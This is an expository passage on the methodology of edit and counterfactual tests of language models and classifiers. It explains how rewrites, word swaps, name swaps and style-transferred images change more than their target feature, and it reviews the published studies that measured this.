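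Baumgartner and colleagues propose a different test, based on a "horizontally surgical" intervention. Such an intervention directly changes at most one thing on each level below the whole, and if it changes both the part and the whole, it changes them at the same time. They prove that if such an intervention changes both, the part is a constituent of the whole. The proof assumes that any change in the whole involves a simultaneous change in some constituent on every lower level. If the altered part were not a constituent, a real constituent on the same level would also have to change, and the intervention would have changed two things on that level.

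One of their examples shows why the restriction is needed. A hammer blow smashes one of an amplifier's transistors and a heat sink that is not connected to anything. The amplification changes, but the heat sink had no part in it. Many rewrites also change features that don't contribute to the effect. A rewriter that turns a favourable review into an unfavourable one may alter 20 words, only six of which carry the sentiment. Swapping a single adjective comes much closer to meeting the definition, although a strict reader could object that it changes several letters at once.

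The nearest equivalent for length would be to pad a curt reply with neutral words and ask people whether it has become more polite. If they say it hasn't, that is some reason to treat length as separate from politeness, at least for replies of that kind. But padding changes more than length, because it also adds particular words. A researcher who is still unsure could report two estimates, one that counts length as part of politeness and one that doesn't.

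### Three kinds of change in a text

The changes that come with an edit fall into three kinds, and whether each causes bias depends on what the researcher wants to know.

*Realising changes* are the ones that the change in the target consists of, such as the swap from "delightful" to "tedious".

*Companion changes* are changes that the target causes or usually occurs with. For example, someone trying to write politely may add a greeting and a fuller explanation, so polite replies tend to be longer.

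*Accidental changes* have no such connection with the target. For example, GPT-4o corrected typos when the task was to change a review's first letter.

Woodward's *Downward Causation and Levels* gives a test for telling realising changes from the other two. Two variables are distinct enough for one to cause the other if any value of the first can be combined with any value of the second. "Saying hello" and "saying hello loudly" fail this test, because nobody can do the second without the first. Politeness and length mostly pass, since replies can be long and rude or short and polite, though a very polite two-word reply is hard to imagine.

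| Question | Realising changes | Companion changes | Accidental changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does rewriting with this prompt do? | Part of the answer | Part of the answer | Part of the answer |
| What is the effect of the feature as it naturally occurs? | Part of the answer | Part of the answer, if the edit makes them in their usual amounts | Bias |
| What is the effect of the feature with all else fixed? | Part of the answer | Bias | Bias |

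The condition in the middle row is easy to miss. Suppose the company's own staff write 10 more words when they are polite, and the model adds 0.1 points for politeness and 0.02 for each word. The natural effect of politeness is then 0.3 points. The language model's rewrites add 25 words, so their effect is 0.6 points. This is twice the natural effect and six times the effect with length fixed, so 0.6 is the answer only to the first question.

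The same change can be of a different kind depending on the test's target. Correcting typos is accidental when the target is the first letter, but it may be part of the intended change when the target is how professional a reply sounds. When the target is politeness, correcting typos is a companion change if careful writers are both politer and better at spelling.

### The bundled effect or the isolated effect?

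Researchers disagree about whether an edit test should measure the isolated effect or the natural effect, as Lin and colleagues call them. The natural effect is also called the *bundled* effect because it includes the companion changes.

One reason to measure the bundled effect is that features rarely occur alone. If a company trains its staff to be polite, their replies will also get longer, and the change in the company's scores will include the effect of length. Removing the accompanying features can also produce texts unlike anything the model normally receives, and its response to those texts may be a poor guide to its ordinary behaviour.

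Sometimes it is impossible to change one feature and hold all the others fixed. If a rewriter adds 10 words of courtesy to an 80-word reply and has to keep it at 80 words, it must cut 10 other words, which changes the content. If it also has to preserve the content, it can only add politeness that takes no extra room, such as a softer verb. Dong describes the same difficulty for variables like total cholesterol, since an intervention on total cholesterol with HDL held fixed becomes an intervention on LDL. The more of the text someone holds fixed, the smaller the part of politeness they measure, until there is nothing left to change.

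Lin and colleagues exclude this extreme by assuming positivity, which requires that the rest of the text not determine whether the feature is present. For sentiment, "the rest" therefore cannot include the words that express it.

The main argument for the isolated effect is that the bundled effect also includes the effects of features that vary with the target. Lin and colleagues give the example of machine-written texts that contain factual errors and also tend to use inflammatory language. If readers react badly, the bundled effect of the errors does not show whether to correct the errors, tone down the language or do both.

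The bundled effect depends on both the scoring model and the writing it is applied to. If another company's staff keep their polite replies as short as their curt ones, the bundled effect there is 0.1 instead of 0.3, even though the scoring model is the same. The effect may also change when people change how they write.

The isolated effect can also depend on which texts are studied, because the feature may matter more in some than in others. Lin and colleagues suggest averaging over either all the texts in a collection or only those that have the feature. Suppose politeness adds 0.5 points in replies to angry customers and 0.1 points in other replies. If 20% of all replies go to angry customers, the average effect over all replies is 0.18 points. If 60% of the polite replies go to angry customers, the average over polite replies is 0.34 points. Neither figure includes any effect of length,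 and a researcher who reports one should say which texts it averages over.

Medical researchers have had a similar argument about obesity. According to Dong, Hernán and Taubman argued that trials which reduced obesity by exercise would find different death rates from trials which reduced it by diet, because exercise and diet also affect health in other ways. They concluded that research meant to inform policy may do better to study the behaviours themselves. Dong replies that obesity could still have a consistent effect of its own even if such trials disagreed. People also want to know about that effect, to explain illness and to predict what will happen when obesity changes for a new reason. For edit tests, Hernán and Taubman's view would be a reason to study the rewriting prompt, while Dong's would be a reason to try to recover the effect of politeness from imperfect rewrites.

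An auditor needs the isolated effect, with the changes that realise politeness left free to vary, to find out whether the model relies on politeness. The same effect is relevant to whether the model will still work where politeness and length no longer go together, as in the hospital with a different writing style. Whether polite writers will get higher scores from the model depends on the bundled effect. An audit may need both. If people writing in a second language send replies that are both curter and shorter, the bundled effect is closer to the disadvantage they face, while the company can use the isolated effects to decide whether to correct the model's response to tone or to length.

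## What else changes when a passage is rewritten?

When a person or a language model edits a passage to change one feature, researchers do not always measure what else the edit changed. When they do, they mostly measure length and wording.

### Edits made by people

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to turn favourable film reviews into unfavourable ones and vice versa. The workers had to make each review fit its new sentiment, keep it coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. The researchers inspected every revision and rejected about 2% because the sentiment had not changed or the revision was spam. This check enforced the change in sentiment, but a revision with unnecessary changes could still pass.

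Two workers revised each review, so the researchers could compare which parts each had changed. They used Jaccard similarity, the number of positions that both workers changed divided by the number that at least one changed. It was 25.5% overall, 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 16.2% for those of more than 300. In the longest reviews, about five of every six changed positions were changed by only one of the two workers.

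Workers can follow the instruction and still produce revisions with low overlap. If a long review contains ten favourable remarks, two careful editors could make it unfavourable by changing different ones. The manipulation is then ambiguous, like setting total cholesterol to medium, because a model may respond differently to the two revisions. Kaushik and colleagues kept one revision of each review at random.

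The workers also made very different kinds of edits. Some replaced an adjective, for example changing "captivating" to "mind numbing". Others put sarcastic quotation marks around the praise, added a remark that there was no reason to watch past ten minutes, or changed a rating from 3 stars to 8. A model that responded only to star ratings would react only to the rating change.

Some off-target features stayed the same. In *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2021) point out that a revised review of a horror film still contains the word "horror". A simple classifier trained on the original reviews treated that word as strongly negative, and the revisions broke the association. They give two explanations of why training on revised reviews helps, one of which assumes that the editor changes the sentiment and holds everything else constant.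 They call the analysis speculative.

The rest of the language changed too. *Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels* (2019) describes the language of the revised reviews as distinctly different from that of the originals. Sentiment alone cannot explain this, because half the originals were favourable and half unfavourable, so reversing them all leaves the same balance. The difference must come from other features, or from the particular ways paid editors express praise and blame. Kaushik and colleagues' first experiments fit this explanation. A neural classifier trained and tested on original reviews was right 79.3% of the time, compared with 89.1% for the same kind of classifier trained and tested on revised reviews. Editors who spend about five minutes on a review may signal its sentiment in more stereotyped ways than the original writers did.

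Gardner and colleagues (2020), who introduced contrast sets, had specialists write the edits, often the researchers who had built the test set. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), which tests classifiers on both kinds of edited film review, also describes the contrast sets as expert-written. Experts probably make fewer careless changes than crowd workers. But if a few experts write a whole set, their habits of phrasing may shift off-target features in the same direction in every pair.

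*CEBaB* (2022), a collection of restaurant reviews by Abraham and colleagues, has narrower edits and a better check. Its editors changed what a short review said about one of four aspects (food, service, ambiance or noise). People then rated the sentiment towards each aspect in the original and edited versions, so a researcher can count how often an edit about service also changed the rating for food. However, the ratings do not cover length or vocabulary, and the aspects overlap, since a complaint about noise is partly a complaint about ambiance.

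### How much language models change

Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, measured the size of a language model's edits. A rubric here is a checklist of pass-or-fail criteria for grading the answer to one question. The researchers took 105 questions from HealthBench, a set of health questions with expert-written rubrics, and had three language models write rival rubrics. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra answered the questions and then edited its own answers to pass or fail either a single criterion or a whole rubric. The researchers told it to change as little as possible, preserve content, structure, wording and tone, and stay as close as possible to the original length.

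| Purpose of the edit | Whole rubric: words changed | Whole rubric: new length | One criterion: words changed | One criterion: new length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass model-written criteria | 78 | 146% | 29 | 115% |
| Pass expert criteria | 118 | 123% | 33 | 106% |
| Fail expert criteria | 277 | 62% | 60 | 92% |
| Fail model-written criteria | 339 | 42% | 63 | 92% |

The figures are averages. "Words changed" is deletions plus insertions, so a replaced word counts twice. The new length is a percentage of the original.

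The edits lengthened answers when they added something and shortened them when they removed something. This is a direction-dependent change, meaning an off-target change that depends on whether the edit adds or removes the target feature. It is hard to detect by testing edits in both directions. Suppose a scoring model's score doesn't depend on the criterion but rises by 0.02 points per word, and the original answer has 200 words. Adding the criterion lengthens the answer by 15% and raises the score by 0.6, while removing it shortens the answer by 8% and lowers the score by 0.32. Together, the two results seem to confirm that the criterion affects the score. If the editor had lengthened the answer in both cases, both edits would have raised the score, and the researcher would have known that something was wrong.

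Part of the change in length is a realising change, because adding a missing dosage to an answer takes words. The criteria averaged 22 to 26 words, and making an answer pass one changed about 30 words, roughly what stating the missing point would take. Making an answer fail a criterion changed about 60 words. The answer may have made the point in several places, or the editor may have replaced it with something else, and a word count can't distinguish between the two.

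Single-criterion edits also affected criteria that the editor had not seen. When an edit made one expert criterion fail, at least one other in the same rubric also failed 53% of the time, and when an edit made one pass, at least one other also passed 29% of the time. Skalnes and colleagues interpret this as redundancy, meaning that the criteria measure similar things. A fat-handed edit could produce the same result, for example by deleting a paragraph that contained both the dosage and a warning. Some of the changes may also be noise from the AI judge that graded the answers. Skalnes and colleagues mention other researchers' proposal to compare each prompt edit with one that preserves the prompt's meaning, such as a paraphrase. The same comparison for these answers would show how many criteria switch between pass and fail when an edit targets none of them.

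Off-target changes also complicate the main finding of Skalnes and colleagues. Answers edited to fail one rubric lost 40% to 70% of the criteria they had passed on the other, while answers edited to pass one rubric rarely made a clear gain on the other. Skalnes and colleagues suggest that the criteria an answer already passes have more in common with each other than the ones it fails do. But the edits that made answers fail a whole rubric removed about half the text, which would probably lower the score on almost any rubric.

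The single-criterion edits help separate these explanations, because even those that made answers fail a criterion left them at 92% of their original length. Making an answer pass a model-written criterion had no effect on the expert rubric in 82% to 87% of cases, compared with 47% to 57% when an answer was made to fail one. This asymmetry therefore doesn't depend on cutting answers in half, though it could depend partly on the amount of editing, since the edits that made answers fail changed twice as many words.

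### Five features in preference models

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used rewrites to test preference models (reward models, and language models that choose the better of two answers). They studied length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. GPT-4o answered each question, then rewrote its answer to have more of the feature. Following RATE, the researchers compared this version with a second rewrite that took the feature out again. Three people also judged each pair.

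On average, the four reward models preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, and people did in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. Three language models acting as judges preferred the more sycophantic answer in about 75% to 85% of pairs, and people did in about half. Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the majority of the human judges in 39.4% of pairs. Further training on examples that penalized the features reduced this to 32.5%.

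Bharadwaj and colleagues intended the other features to stay the same, so that the two texts in each jargon pair, for instance, would be roughly equal in length, but they report no measurements that would confirm this. They instruct GPT-4o to change nothing else when adding length or structure, but when adding jargon they ask for specialised terminology without that restriction. The prompt printed for removing structure is identical to the one for removing sycophancy, which is probably a misprint.

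The sample answers suggest that changing one feature also changed others. In the length example, a 10-word sentence about exercise becomes 41 words. It also gains technical terms such as "cortisol", says that people "may experience" benefits the original stated flatly, and recommends at least 30 minutes a day. The jargon example also gets longer, from 9 words to 15. These samples illustrate what the features mean, so they could be more extreme than a typical pair.

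In an actual test case for vagueness, the question was how researchers had studied clarification questions, and models preferred a vague answer to the specific one that people preferred. The vague answer also has eight headings, such as "Data Utilization", while the specific one is ordinary prose. Models preferred the more structured answer 89.5% of the time in the structure test, so the headings could explain the models' choice here just as well as the vagueness could.

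Models and people judged the same pairs, so they disagree about these answers whatever else GPT-4o changed. Which features cause the disagreement is less certain. If the jargon rewrites were also longer, some of the disagreement over jargon could be about length. The corrective training has the same weakness, because a reward model trained to give the jargon rewrites lower scores could learn to penalize anything else they have in common.

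### Automatic checks

*VoirDire* automatically checks each rewrite and discards it if it fails. A rewrite must keep every number, contain as many negations as the original and add no web addresses. It must also stay within limits on length and share enough content words with the original, again measured by Jaccard similarity, with thresholds that depend on the type of edit. A rewrite that makes the text more concise must have 55% to 92% of the original length and a similarity of at least 0.55. One that adds hedging must have 95% to 140% of the length and a similarity of at least 0.7. An 80-word reply could gain about 32 words in a hedging edit and still pass, which is more than the 25 words that caused the problem in the politeness example.

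The checks found one clear failure, in a task where AI judges rated whole research papers. The rewriter, a small open model called Llama-3.1-8B, did not preserve the papers' numbers. VoirDire used only mechanical edits for that task. In other tasks, these include wrapping a text in tags or putting a quotation mark at the start of each line, and a program can confirm that the text itself is unchanged. Mechanical edits are the cleanest available, but they can't change qualities such as how polite a reply is.

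The checks miss other changes. One rewrite shortens a Yelp review from 230 characters to 178, well within the length limits. The reviewer had written "I love the outside patio and bar area", but the rewrite calls the area "nice" and omits that the reviewer was pleased to see the wines. The judges had to infer the star rating, so the rewrite needed to preserve the strength of the reviewer's enthusiasm. The checks for numbers and negations had nothing to detect because the review contains neither. This is a single example, but the researchers chose it for its brevity and without looking at the judges' scores.

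VoirDire acknowledges that its checks do not guarantee that a rewrite preserves the quality the judges are supposed to assess. In a simulation, its estimate of what the judges wrongly respond to got worse as more of the edits changed that quality, or changed it by more. The estimate was still wrong when there was no sampling error.

Discarding failed rewrites also makes the test overrepresent passages that are easy to rewrite, since rewrites of passages full of numbers are more likely to fail. A model may respond differently to the discarded passages.

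### What each measurement misses

Word-level comparisons are exact and take little compute, but different measures can rank the same edits differently. In Skalnes and colleagues' results, passing a whole model-written rubric changed fewer words than passing an expert one (78 against 118) but lengthened answers by more on average (46% against 23%). A few short answers that grew to several times their length could explain this, because they raise an average of percentages much more than an average of word counts. Neither measure reflects meaning. Inserting "not" changes only one word, and replacing "love" with "like" doesn't change the word count.

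An attribute classifier is a model that labels or scores a text for a feature such as formality or sentiment. Running classifiers on the original and the rewrite can reveal changes in meaning or tone, but only in the features they check. Classifiers that didn't check spelling would have missed the typo corrections in RATE's test. Yes-or-no labels also miss differences of degree, since an answer with two technical terms and one with twenty may both count as containing jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o label answers in the reward models' training data for lists, jargon and vagueness. Applying all three labels to every set of edited pairs would have shown how often the vague answers gained lists.

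Classifiers can also respond to the wrong feature. *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift* (Wang, 2026) surveys methods that identify authors by style and finds that many also pick up topic and genre. In one experiment, the accuracy of a classifier that relied on three-character sequences fell from 100% to 44.6% when researchers swapped the domains of the training and test texts. In a study of two Greek newspaper writers, four of ten common function words (small grammatical words) varied significantly with topic. A style classifier might therefore report a change of style when a rewrite has changed only the topic. Anyone using a classifier to check edits should first find out what it responds to, which may take another edit test.

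Human readers can notice changes that nobody listed in advance, but researchers tend to ask them narrower questions. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked which answer was better, and CEBaB's ratings cover sentiment. Readers also disagree with each other. For the length pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues report 71.9% agreement after leaving out ties and three-way splits. This score counts a two-to-one vote as two-thirds, so the three judges were unanimous on only about one in six of the remaining pairs. If judgments of tone are as noisy, detecting a small shift in tone would take a great many judgments.

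Researchers can also train a classifier to tell edited passages from originals, which requires no list of features. If equal numbers of edits go in each direction, as in the film reviews, the target feature is balanced across the two groups, so the classifier cannot use it to identify the edited passages. Success then suggests that the groups differ in some other way, but does not show how. This method can miss changes that depend on the direction of the edit. For example, if an editor adds ten words when making a review unfavourable and cuts ten when making one favourable, the edited and original reviews will have the same average length. The researcher could test each direction separately, but the classifier could then succeed just by detecting the sentiment.

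## What else changes when a single word or name is swapped?

Swapping one word avoids many of the problems of rewriting a passage, because the rest of the text stays the same. But any two words differ in several ways. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the customer-service scoring model prefers formal language, and replaces "cheap" with "inexpensive" in every reply. The new word is more formal, but it is also longer, rarer, and more favorable to the product, since "cheap" can mean badly made. The model's tokenizer, which splits text into the tokens the model reads, may also break "inexpensive" into several pieces and keep "cheap" whole. A change in the score could come from any of these differences.

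### Matching words on frequency and length

Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, had this problem long before anyone tested language models. Suppose an experimenter tests whether people recognise nouns faster than verbs. People recognise common words faster than rare ones, so they would probably recognise common nouns faster than rare verbs even if the part of speech made no difference. Experimenters usually solve this by choosing nouns and verbs with the same average frequency and length, which makes the off-target change zero for those two features. According to *Statistics in Psycholinguistics*, the field regards constructing such matched lists as an essential skill. But the list of features to match keeps growing.

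Cutler (1981) asked, in the subtitle of *Making up materials is a confounded nuisance*, whether anyone would still be able to run psycholinguistic experiments in 1990. According to Lewis and Vladeanu (2006), the argument was that researchers were discovering new variables so quickly that controlling them all would become impossible. Suppose, for example, that an experimenter has 1,000 candidate verbs, and one in five is close enough to a given noun on any one feature. Matching on frequency leaves 200 verbs, adding length leaves 40, adding the age at which people learn the word leaves eight, and adding the number of similarly spelled words leaves one or two. Adding a fifth feature will probably leave none.

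Experiments continued after 1990, but researchers matched words on only some features. According to Lewis and Vladeanu, researchers almost always control for frequency and length but are more selective about other features. An experimenter can also measure the features of every word and adjust for them by regression. This does not require matched lists, but it does require a correct model of how each feature affects the outcome.

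Even when researchers match their materials, the matching can be weaker than it looks. Politzer-Ahles and Chen reviewed 63 experimental articles from the 2017 volume of a psycholinguistics journal and found that 48% used a significance test to decide whether materials or participants were matched. For example, if a study's nouns and verbs did not differ significantly in length, the researchers treated length as controlled. *A common misapplication of statistical inference* (2016) calls this practice conceptually misguided and warns of its high error rates. With short lists, a test can easily miss a large difference. Participants also read those particular words, so a difference in length between the two lists can affect the results even if nouns and verbs in general are equally long. The same is true of a model in an edit test, so the size of an off-target difference is more useful to report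 than its p-value.

### Grammatical minimal pairs and SLOR

To test whether a language model has learned a grammar rule, researchers often compare the probabilities it gives to the two sentences of a minimal pair. If "the keys are here" is more probable than "the keys is here", the model passes. A sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so every extra token lowers the total, and rare tokens usually lower it more than common ones. Length and word frequency therefore affect the comparison, although they have much less effect on people's judgments of acceptability.

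The standard correction is the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR:

SLOR = (p − u) / ℓ

Here p is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the sentence, u is the sum of the logarithms of each token's overall frequency, regardless of context, and ℓ is the number of tokens. Subtracting u compensates for rare words, and dividing by ℓ turns the total into an average per token.

Suppose a weak model gives these results. The numbers are invented, but "is" really is a more common word than "are".

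| Sentence | p | u | ℓ | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the keys are here | −20.8 | −25 | 4 | 1.05 |
| the keys is here | −20.0 | −24 | 4 | 1.00 |

The ungrammatical sentence has the higher raw probability, but the grammatical one has the higher SLOR. Both sentences have four tokens, so dividing by length doesn't affect the ranking, and the reversal comes entirely from the frequency correction.

SLOR assumes that every model needs the full frequency correction. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2025), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, tested this assumption with a more flexible score called MORCELA:

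MORCELA = (p − βu + γ) / ℓ

β sets how much of the frequency correction to apply, and γ adjusts the correction for length. SLOR is the special case where β is 1 and γ is 0. The researchers estimated both numbers separately for each model, using people's ratings of 1,450 sentences from a linguistics journal. The models came from two families of open models, Pythia and OPT.

For the Pythia models, β was always below 1 and γ always above 0, so SLOR overcorrected for both frequency and length. The models whose scores agreed best with people's ratings, mostly the larger ones, needed the least correction for frequency. Tjuatja and colleagues attribute this to their better use of context. A chemical name is rare in general but common in an article about that chemical, and a model that can predict it there does not need a correction for its rarity.

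Models appeared to agree more closely with people when their scores were corrected with MORCELA instead of SLOR. For the two largest Pythia models, MORCELA raised the correlation with human ratings by up to 0.17 over SLOR and by up to 0.33 over raw log probability. The reported figures imply correlations of roughly 0.33 for raw log probability, 0.49 for SLOR and 0.66 for MORCELA. All three are below the 0.86 correlation between two random halves of the human ratings.

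But most of this improvement may not carry over to minimal pairs. Estimating β alone brought little or no gain, whereas estimating γ alone matched the full score for the smallest Pythia models. When two sentences have the same number of tokens, γ adds the same amount to both and cannot change which one scores higher, though β still can. In the example above, the grammatical sentence scores higher only if β is greater than 0.8, so a model with an estimated β of 0.7 would fail the test that it passed under SLOR.

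Sentences also differ in what they describe. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same words and length, so SLOR corrects them equally, but the first describes a more likely event. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) argue that a sentence's probability depends on both its grammaticality and the probability of its message. They found that GPT-2, an early language model, gave "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge". Only the second is grammatical, but people rarely write about several moons.

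Hu and colleagues tested this account on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. The probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were strongly correlated, as they should be if both largely reflect the same message, and the correlation was generally weaker when the meanings differed more. The researchers also pooled the English sentences and tried to separate grammatical from ungrammatical ones using five scores, including SLOR. With the best score, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence outscored a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, where chance is 50%. On the original pairs, the models chose the grammatical sentence about 80% of the time. Correcting for length and frequency therefore did not make up for unmatched meanings.

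A difference in token count can bias a comparison between two sentences, but not always in the same direction. *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024) found that such differences biased methods that compare sentence probabilities. Asking the model whether a sentence is acceptable, and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", was more robust. But Hu and colleagues argue that such questions underestimate a model's grammatical ability, because they also test whether it can interpret the word "grammatical". *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) found that GPT-2 tended to score sentences with more tokens higher, while BERT and XLM tended to favor those with fewer.

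### Stereotype benchmarks

Researchers also use paired sentences to test whether models reproduce stereotypes. Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) examined four such benchmarks in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*. StereoSet mostly keeps the social group fixed and changes what the sentence says about it, while CrowS-Pairs changes the group. WinoBias and Winogender change a pronoun to test whether the model still identifies whom it refers to. Four of the researchers checked random samples of 100 tests, and all 120 of Winogender's, for a long list of possible flaws.

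| Benchmark | No flaws found | No flaws, or only basic ones |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, words within a sentence | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, choice of next sentence | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, solvable from syntax | 38% | 48% |
| WinoBias, requires world knowledge | 22% | 28% |
| Winogender | 58% | 59% |

The basic flaws include spelling mistakes, unequal sentence lengths and changes beyond the intended one. One CrowS-Pairs item contrasts "He is Asian and nerdy" with "She is white and outgoing", which changes gender, race and personality together. Repairing every basic flaw would raise the share of sound CrowS-Pairs items only from 3% to 7%. Many of the other flaws concern what the items are meant to test. For example, one pair contrasts a Scottish racehorse with an American one, which does not clearly stereotype any group of people.

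Correcting for word frequency would miss some of the subtler off-target changes. In one pair, a construction worker's "wheelbarrow" or "wheelchair" gets stuck in gravel. CrowS-Pairs already allows for the frequency of the swapped words by scoring the rest of the sentence given those words. But "wheelbarrow" also occurs more often near "construction" and "gravel", so a model could prefer that version without having any association with disability. Blodgett and colleagues point out that the correction would also hide a model's general preference for sentences with male pronouns, which might be worth knowing about.

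Changing the group can also make a sentence less natural. People seldom write "a straight man", because readers usually assume a man is straight unless told otherwise. Swapping "gay" for "straight" therefore changes how unusual the sentence is as well as the group it mentions. Leaving out "straight" would sound more natural, but the two sentences would differ in length and only one would name a group.

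Blodgett and colleagues did not rescore any models after removing the flawed pairs. Their counts are a good reason to distrust a benchmark's overall score but do not show whether the models would look more or less biased on the remaining pairs.

### What a name signals

Name swaps look like the cleanest edit. In a 2004 field experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers comparable résumés under different names. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) report in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* that applicants with White-associated names received about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-associated names. Researchers now run the same test on language models, often with thousands of prompts.

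*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of résumé screening, notes that names suggest not only race and gender but also social class, region and when a family immigrated. It cites research by the sociologist Michael Gaddis, who found that people associate a name less strongly with a race if it is common among highly educated mothers of that race. If an audit's Black-associated names also suggest less educated parents than its White-associated names do, the audit cannot separate the effect of race from that of class.

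Matching names on class is difficult. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), an audit of AI housing recommendations, uses Bertrand and Mullainathan's 36 first names and reports how they rank by the typical education of the mothers who chose them. The names are ranked within each race, so a high-ranking Black-associated name and a high-ranking White-associated name may still suggest different classes. Published research on the class that people infer from each name presents its results in a chart, without a table of the values.

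In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) gave four models profiles for hiring, lending and medical triage that differed only in the name, which was chosen to signal one of three racial groups and one of two genders. When they checked how the names were perceived, the intended race was almost always clear, but perceived social class varied with race. In the hiring results that passed their statistical tests, names associated with White men received the lowest scores, though the effect was small. Morla and colleagues say that any such disparity is a response to everything the name conveys, so the result does not establish that the models penalized race. They could not correct for class, and doing so might change the conclusion.

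### Audits that control for other features of names

Token count is easier to control. A tokenizer may keep "Emily" whole but split "Emilee" in two, as Nayeem and Rafiei point out. They tested 7,469 fairly common names on the tokenizers of 12 language models. Of the names associated with White men, 64.8% stayed whole in at least one tokenizer, compared with only 12.1% of those associated with Black women. Differences by race and gender remained after adjusting for the names' frequency and length in letters. An ordinary name swap can therefore change both race and token count.

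An and Rudinger (*Nichelle and Nancy*, 2023) tested whether token count explains why models treat names differently. They placed 686 names in multiple-choice questions about social situations and recorded which wrong answers a version of BERT chose. For the name "Nichelle", for instance, it chose 183 of the 5,457 wrong answers containing the word "violent". They then checked whether they could tell a name's group from its pattern of errors.

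The model's errors varied with both race and token count. Among women's names that were a single token, the errors perfectly distinguished Black-associated names from White-associated ones, so the racial difference remained after controlling for token count. The errors also differed by token count among names of the same race and gender. The results were weaker for two other models, and all three are old and small by current standards. The test detects any consistent difference in errors, even one too small to matter in practice.

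Nayeem and Rafiei looked for the effect of token count in newer models. They made 200 pairs of names with the same associated race and gender and similar frequency and length, but one name in each pair was a single token and the other was two or three. They measured how strongly the models' middle layers favoured adjectives such as "excellent" when processing each name. On average, single-token names brought the models closer to the relevant judgment in tests about fellowships, hiring, medical concern and loans. But by the final layer, the difference had shrunk for fellowships and reversed for hiring and medical concern. The measurements show that token count can accompany differences inside a model, but not that it made the final decisions unfair. Nayeem and Rafiei also could not observe how often each name had appeared in training, which might explain both its token count and the model's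 response.

In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) estimated the effects of a name's gender, age, popularity and race together. They asked five small open models to choose between two names to complete a sentence, such as one about someone celebrating a 45th birthday. Half the comparisons used names of the same gender from different decades, and half used names of different genders from the same decade. The order of the two names had the largest effect, followed by gender, age, popularity and race.

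The adjustment matters most for race. Bhetwal and colleagues conclude that all the models favour White-associated names, and the names that the models chose most often do fit this description. But after adjustment, the estimated effect of race was slightly in the opposite direction for two of the five models, Llama and Gemma, so their apparent preference may come from the popularity or age of the names. The researchers found no relationship between a name's token count and its chance of being chosen, but they took their names from lists of the 500 most popular, which may have contained too few multi-token names to show one. Some of the age effect is reasonable inference rather than bias, since a name from the 2010s is a poor guess for someone turning 45.

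Using several lists of names does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested three models on requests for medical, salary and legal advice, signalling the user's race by a name, a dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement. Three lists of names with little overlap changed the models' answers in almost the same way, with correlations of about 0.99. But Black-associated and White-associated names also changed the answers in almost the same way, again with a correlation of about 0.99. Much of the agreement between the lists could therefore come from giving the model any name at all.

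The conclusion about bias depended on how the researchers signalled race. Names usually produced little average difference between Black and White users, but dialect and explicit statements often produced a difference. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, it appeared to favour Black users with some signals and White users with others. Dialect changes grammar and vocabulary throughout the request, so it doesn't isolate the effect of race any better than a name does.

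Auditors can also mistake chance for bias. Morla and colleagues found this error in an earlier draft of their own paper. They had compared the gap between the highest and lowest scores across six groups with the gap between two repeated runs. The gap across groups was about 2.4 times as large, which they interpreted as substantial disparity. But the range of six random draws is, on average, about 2.25 times the difference between two, so nearly all of the apparent disparity could have been noise.

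The format of the question can matter as much as the name. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a preregistered study by Vohra and Ravikiran, who changed only the names on applications in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after statistical correction. Asking a model to rank the applicants instead of rating them changed the results about as much as changing the names did.

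## What else changes when an image or an agent's situation is edited?

An editor can change one word in a sentence without changing the others, but every part of a photograph contributes to shape, texture and colour at once. Smoothing away a cat's fur pattern also blurs some of the edges of its ears. Similarly, moving one object in an AI agent's surroundings changes the agent's route, its view and the difficulty of its task.

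### Cue-conflict images

The best-known cue-conflict images come from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2019). CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, were then the usual kind of image classifier, and ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers used neural style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make images such as an aeroplane with the texture of clocks. People shown these images mostly named the shape, while the CNNs mostly named the texture. This result became known as the texture bias of CNNs, and the test became a standard way to measure what classifiers respond to.

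Style transfer is used here to change texture, but it changes other features too. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the transferred patterns contain the second object's colours and pieces of its shape, such as contours and parts of silhouettes. A network that answers "clock" may therefore be responding to part of a clock's outline.

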